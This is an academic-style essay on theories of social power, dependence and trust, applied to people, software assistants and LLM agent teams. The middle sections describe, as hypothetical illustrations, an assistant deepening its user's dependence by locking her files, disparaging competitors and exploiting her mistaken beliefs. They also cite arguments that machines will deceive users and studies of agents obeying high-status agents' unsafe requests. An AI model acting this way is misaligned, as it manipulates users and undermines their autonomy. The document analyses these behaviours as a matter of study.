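The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot explained institutional power differently in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). On their account, an agent in a certain role has this power when the institution's rules make its act count as bringing about a result. For example, when a priest says certain words at a wedding, this counts as marrying the couple. Jones, Artikis and Pitt give further examples in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, including validating a will, appointing someone to a post and changing a law.

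Weddings are a problem for the definition of power-of as ability plus permission. An actor who plays a priest may know the words, stand in a real church and have everyone's permission to speak, but he does not have the power to marry anyone. A real priest can have that power without permission. Under some rules, a wedding he conducts is valid even if his bishop has forbidden him to conduct weddings, though he may get in trouble for it.

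A defender of the theory could say that the actor lacks the ability after all, because the words are a plan for marrying people only when a priest says them. This gives the right answer, but it assumes the institution's rule about which plans work, and the theory doesn't explain that rule. The definition itself has to change to handle the disobedient priest. Tummolini and Castelfranchi's "collective permission" would help if it means that the group lets his words count as a marriage, not just that it allows him to say them.

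Castelfranchi better explains why the rule matters. A rule can settle that two people are married, but for much of what marriage brings, the couple depend on tax officials, hospital staff and landlords who know the rule and act on it. This explains how institutional power works, but does not reduce it to ability and dependence. These people treat the couple as married because they believe the wedding was valid, and one cannot describe that belief without mentioning the rule.

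Jones and colleagues also warn against models that are convenient for a computer but leave the main concept unexplained. They criticise a model of normative power by Oren, Luck and Miles, in which the entry "professor(x)" means that anyone in the role of professor can exercise a certain power, such as obliging a student to write a conference paper. Only the English description explains what it means to be able to exercise the power. The same is true of "authority_over" in the soccer example. Carabelea and colleagues say that they do not define roles and norms and mean to complement research that does. They also left institutional empowerment, the act of conferring a power, for later work. Grossi, Dignum and Meyer (2007) included empowerment, roles and norms in a formal account of institutions, and related institutions to the structure of organisations.

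### How much power explains

Menge (2018) raises a more general doubt about whether power can be used as an explanation at all. In *The role of power in social explanation*, he argues that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable cause, one that has its typical influence in many different social settings. He examines theories that base power on force, access to resources or collective acceptance, and concludes that none of them succeeds.

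In one of Menge's examples, a boss can make her employees work overtime because they fear she will fire them. Her threat is real only because the personnel department, the IT department and security carry out her decisions, which they do because everyone likes her and hates to see her sad. If she became less lovable, she would lose her power. Her case therefore does little to explain why employees elsewhere work unpaid overtime.

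Castelfranchi's theory draws on both resources and collective acceptance, but it does not need a single cause called power, so the objection does not seem to apply to it. An analyst using the theory would describe the boss's situation by listing what she and her staff can do, want and believe, including the staff's affection for her. This makes the theory less general than those Menge rejects, because the analyst has to find out people's goals and beliefs in each new case. Those goals and beliefs then explain most of what happens, and "power" is a name for how they combine.

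The objection applies more strongly to the influence formula, under which A's printer gives A influence over everything B can do. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Menge discusses, held that great influence in one area does not imply great influence in another, and that researchers have to check each case. The later theorist Steven Lukes saw power as a capacity that extends across many issues. Castelfranchi's definition of dependence is close to Dahl's view because it always specifies a goal. The influence formula matches Lukes's view but lacks the evidence that Dahl asked for.

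## Power between people and machines

An accounting program can work out a tax bill that its user could not, but the user has to sign the return and pay. In Castelfranchi's terms, each has powers that the other lacks. Nora, a hypothetical illustrator, uses a software assistant for her accounts, mail and calendar. If she cannot do her tax return alone and knows it, she will photograph every receipt the assistant asks for. If she thinks she can manage without the assistant, she may ignore the request, even if she is wrong. The assistant's influence therefore depends on what Nora believes about her abilities and the assistant's.

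### What each side believes

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, restated the theory to cover human and artificial agents together. They describe a person and a program in the same way, by their beliefs, goals, actions, plans and resources. A task combines a goal with the action that achieves it, though the action can be left open. One agent objectively depends on another for a task if it lacks the power to do the task and the other has that power:

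ObjDep(i, j, τ) = LoPow(i, τ) ∧ Pow(j, τ)

Here i and j are the agents, τ is the task, and LoPow means a lack of power.

This formula correctly handles two cases that the 2005 version got wrong. Nobody depends on anyone for a perpetual-motion machine, because nobody has the power to build one. If B wants a document and does not mind how it is made, B depends on both the owner of the printer and the agent who can copy by hand. But the new definition of power includes only abilities and resources, so a modeller would have to treat Nora's permission as a resource to represent the assistant's need for her signature.

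Power also comes in degrees in this version. An agent's degree of ability is its probability of success, from 0 to 1. An agent with the power to do a task scores above a high threshold, and an agent without it scores below a lower one. An assistant that gets 70% of tax returns right may well fall between the two. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such cases uncertain, but they also define lacking power as not having it, which rules out any case in between. Defining a lack of power by the lower threshold alone would solve the problem.

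Nora can misjudge her dependence in several ways:

| | Nora is wrong about herself | Nora is wrong about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She misses a real dependence | She thinks she can do the return, but she can't | She thinks the assistant can't do it, but it can |
| She imagines a dependence | She thinks she can't do the return, but she can | She thinks the assistant can do it, but it can't |

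She can also misjudge the assistant's abilities and her own at the same time. If she overrates the assistant, she may send off a faulty return. If she underrates herself, she can become more autonomous just by finding out what she can do.

The assistant can also be wrong about Nora, including about her goals. It may assume she wants the lowest possible tax bill when she would rather have a return she understands. Each side may also have beliefs about what the other believes. An assistant that knows Nora underrates herself could correct her or exploit her mistake.

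### Negotiation power

To see how Falcone and Castelfranchi measure an agent's bargaining position, suppose that Carol still needs her translation from ancient Greek. Three colleagues can do it, and each needs her to reset a server. The first has no other requests, the second has one and the third has three, all from people who can offer something in return. Carol's objective potential for negotiation is the sum, over everyone who can do the translation, of

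D × a × b / (1 + r)

D is 1 if the colleague depends on Carol and 0 otherwise, a is the colleague's ability to translate, b is Carol's ability to reset the server, and r is the number of rival requests. If everyone has full ability, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. If each colleague's ability is 0.9 and Carol's is 0.8, the total falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.26. A fourth translator who doesn't depend on Carol would leave the total unchanged, because D would be 0.

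These exchanges can happen only if people know they are possible. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore define a second measure, which includes a partner only if both sides believe that the partner can do the task and needs something in return. If the first colleague does not know that Carol can reset servers, her total drops from 1.75 to 0.75.

The measure can show whether Carol's position has improved, but it is a rough guide. Four colleagues who each have three rival requests give the same total as one colleague who has none, although Carol needs only one translation and might prefer the colleague who is free. The measure also does not count her learning Greek herself, which would let her refuse a bad offer. It leaves out how much anyone wants the help, too, because Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the value of the goal to future work.

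### Why dependence needs trust

For Falcone and Castelfranchi, trust requires believing that the other is willing to help as well as able to. If Nora believes that she depends on the assistant, she already believes that it can help, but she may doubt that it will. For example, she may be sure that it can compare insurance policies but suspect that it recommends the one that pays the assistant's maker a commission.

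As with John and Carol, the other side is often willing to help because it has needs of its own. An exchange therefore requires each side to depend on the other and trust it.

The degree of trust in an agent is its believed ability times its believed willingness. If Nora puts the assistant's ability at 0.9 and its willingness at 0.5, her trust in it is 0.45. An agent's "trust capital" for a task is the sum of everyone's trust in it for that task. Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise theories of social capital for paying too little attention to beliefs. In their view, a connection becomes capital only through trust, so anyone who can change people's beliefs can change the capital.

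An agent's trust capital may differ from its real trustworthiness, from its own opinion of itself, and from what it thinks others believe about it. An agent that discovers others overrate it can improve until it deserves their trust, or it can exploit the mistake, counting on them not to check.

### How to make someone dependent

Falcone and Castelfranchi list ways in which an agent can increase others' dependence on it. The examples with Nora's assistant are only illustrations.

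An agent can reduce another agent's powers, or convince that agent that it has lost them. For example, the assistant might store Nora's accounts in a format that no other program can open. An agent can also give another agent a new goal. If the assistant shows Nora a daily punctuality score that only the assistant can calculate, she may start wanting to keep it high.

Another method is to make competitors look less able or less willing. If the assistant convinces Nora that rival programs lose data, she has fewer partners to turn to and her negotiation potential falls. The assistant can also improve its work and advertise the improvement, perhaps with a certificate from an accountants' association. Falcone and Castelfranchi explain that such a signal is credible because it is costly to obtain, and that it often requires a trusted third party.

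The formulas do not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, since the relevant condition is Nora's belief that she needs the assistant. She may also lose a skill or acquire a goal without the assistant planning it. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that other agents, changes in the environment or the user herself can have the same effect. Her dependence therefore does not prove that anyone set out to create it.

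The paper reports no experiment, only a plan to run a simulation next. It lists ways an assistant could make its user dependent, but not which of them real assistants use or how well they work.

### Deception, masks and delegates

Castelfranchi expected machines to deceive people, and not always for bad reasons. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, he gives the example of a database misleading an unauthorised user to protect a secret. A bidding agent has to conceal how much its owner would pay. A personal assistant might deceive its user for her own good, much as a doctor may say little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient. He asks whether software will take over this paternalism, and whether trust between people and such machines would be morally acceptable.

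He also asks whether designers could use agents to empower consumers. He observes that businesses were developing electronic commerce mainly to benefit sellers, who know more than buyers, and that agents could reduce buyers' disadvantage. Nora's assistant could strengthen her position against insurers this way, even as she came to depend on it.

In *Modeling the Social Intelligence We Need*, a 2013 talk, Castelfranchi asked whether computers can help people cooperate without themselves understanding the rules those people follow. He also asked how power relations emerge from interaction.

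A program that represents power relations could be used to hide them. *Conviviality Masks in Multiagent Systems* (Caire, Villata and colleagues, 2008) defines a conviviality mask as a change to social dependencies that hides power relations and social structures to make interaction easier. The paper extends dependence networks to record who creates each dependence. In its example of a teleconference in a virtual world, one participant supplies material to others but needs nothing from them, so he is hard to motivate to take part. Once he depends on a colleague for money, everyone in the meeting can belong to a coalition in which each member gives and receives something.

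The coordinator can also give the others a new goal that requires them to consult someone who feels left out. This is the same method as giving Nora a punctuality score, but with a friendlier purpose. Other masks do weaken the powerful, such as anonymous comments that let employees contradict their boss.

But Caire and colleagues also consider disabling a participant's ability to speak French, to keep French speakers from forming a group that excludes the rest. They mention software that would block statements inconsistent with the meeting's agreed beliefs. Participants cannot easily object to such a restriction if they cannot see who imposed it. Caire and colleagues acknowledge that these powers can make a group less convivial. They illustrate their model but do not test it on users.

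Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, focuses on how people use technology to get others to do what they want through coercion, seduction, force, manipulation or leadership. The people exercising power do not have to be present, because an artefact can act as their delegate. A speed bump slows drivers down by itself, while a speed camera does so only because the authorities use its pictures to punish offenders.

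Seduction, as Brey describes it, is close to dependence. Offering a reward is an exercise of power only if the reward is important and scarce and the other person has few alternatives. A vending machine that charges $100 for a bottle of water in the middle of a desert therefore exercises power, while an ordinary vending machine does not.

If the maker of Nora's assistant chose the closed file format to stop her from leaving, Brey would attribute the power to the maker. Falcone and Castelfranchi can include the maker in their network as another agent, but their formulas do not distinguish an assistant acting for itself from one acting for its maker. Brey holds that exercising power always requires intention, although a power relation can exist without it. Dependence that nobody planned is easier to describe in Castelfranchi's terms.

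### Is power still missing from agent research?

In *Bases of Social Power for Agents* (2013), Pereira, Prada and Santos argued that existing approaches, including Castelfranchi's work on dependence, ignored the contrasting effects of different bases of power. They took five bases from the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise and "referent" power, which a person has over people who identify with them.

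In their model, each base of power contributes a force equal to a probability times a magnitude. The agent adds these forces to its own gain or loss from the action and acts if the total is above zero. Their example is a father who tells his son when to be home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going home is a loss of 3 for the son, the norm of obeying his father has a force of 2, and losing his allowance has a magnitude of 4. If he thinks there is an even chance of losing it, the total is −3 + 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and he goes home. If he thinks the chance is only one in ten, the total is −0.6, and he stays out.

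This gives agents a way to refuse, which the 2005 formula for influence lacked. The drawback is that norms, threats and personal wishes must all go on one scale, although Castelfranchi holds that goals are not interchangeable.

In *Towards Social Power Intelligent Agents* (2015), Pereira and colleagues still described social power as "little explored in virtual agents". They built characters that could recognise and use it, and a user study gave encouraging results. Their full account, *Integrating social power into the decision-making of cognitive agents* (2016), reports evidence that the model helps create believable and interesting scenarios. This evidence supports using the model in games and training, but does not show that agents work together better when they reason about power.

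### Authority among language-model agents

Many of today's agents run on large language models, and developers often organise them into teams with a manager. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what the manager's authority adds. Two kinds of team with the same roles, models and data wrote business reports on 43 laptops, in 86 runs altogether. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in one kind of team, but could only comment in the other.

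A panel of five language models rated the reports from teams without this authority slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 out of 5, against 4.62) and also higher for clarity. The teams with authority used 51.5% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

The difference arose during revision. Both kinds of team wrote similar first drafts, but when the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and softened its claims. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports, but their judgments did not settle which kind was better. They often disagreed with each other, and when they had a preference, they chose the report from the team without authority 54% of the time.

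The writer complied with the manager even though it needed nothing from the manager and faced no penalty for ignoring it. This case resembles that of the soccer player who obeys his coach in his last match, and it supports treating authority as a source of power separate from dependence. It also shows that a manager can get compliance without getting better work.

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested the effect of status alone. Two model instances rated the sentiment of film reviews, learned each other's status, saw each other's ratings and could then change their own. When both were the same small model, the "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, while the "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%.

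When the models differed in ability, the weaker one gave way in about three-quarters of trials whatever its status. The stronger one gave way in 37% of trials when it was the senior and about 75% when it was the junior. The weaker model may simply change its answers more readily, so this is not clear evidence that it recognised a more capable partner. Barkett used GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are old and small models by the standards of late 2026.

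PsyPost reports similar effects in conversations between agents. The Qwen model changed its position 25% of the time when a low-status agent argued with it, and nearly 31% when a high-status agent made the same argument. Low-status agents were also more likely to carry out an unsafe request from a high-status one. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "authority deference bias" for cases where an agent labeled as an authority sways decisions more than its evidence justifies.

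These studies examine power without using Castelfranchi's concepts. Barkett starts from a sociological theory of how people form expectations of one another's competence. Agachan and colleagues draw on organisation theory and on MOISE+, a language for describing roles and authority. Sichman and Boissier, two of Castelfranchi's collaborators, helped to develop MOISE+. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents rate one another's actions for respect and for attempts to command, negotiate or submit. These ratings record how other agents perceive an action, but they don't measure whether one agent needs another.

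In *IMPACT*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulate a dinner party in ancient Pompeii with ten agents that depend on one another. They observe that agents in simulations of everyday life usually plan on their own, so a guest may walk into the dining room before the host has invited anyone. Their agents wait for the people they need. They can ask others to change their plans only if their role allows it, and the others can decline. Thirty-seven people rated the full system as more coherent and believable than two simpler versions. The design comes close to Castelfranchi's combination of need and permission, although Liu and colleagues base it on theories of joint action.

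His own ideas are still used mainly in research on trust. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) draws on his work with Falcone. Emiliano Lorini, a co-author, had earlier written about trust with both men. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) cites the 1990 paper.

### People who depend on chatbots

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes a complaint much like Castelfranchi's from 1990. It argues that language models are becoming social actors that affect the distribution of power, but computational social scientists have mostly asked whether the models can substitute for human subjects.

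*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of power between users and a chatbot, and comes partly from Anthropic, the chatbot's maker. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. They also looked for factors that might make this more likely, including dependence on the chatbot and treating it as an authority.

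Severe cases were rare. The Decoder reports reliance and dependency in 1 in 2,500 conversations, and treating the chatbot as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Some users called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Both factors were correlated with a higher risk of disempowerment, though this does not show that they caused it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average.

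These rates do not measure how many people depend on the chatbot in Castelfranchi's sense. The classifier looked for signs in single conversations, such as a user saying she could not get through the day without the chatbot. A user who has lost the ability to do her accounts without noticing would leave no such sign.

Castelfranchi's idea of power also differs from that of Sharma and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues do not regard people as disempowered merely because they use GPS instead of navigating by the stars, but by Castelfranchi's definition these people depend on GPS if they cannot find their way without it. Conversely, someone short of time might ask a chatbot to write her comment on a plan to clear a forest. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's formula, she does not depend on the chatbot, because she could have written the comment herself. Sharma and colleagues still count her as disempowered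 if the comment misstates her views.
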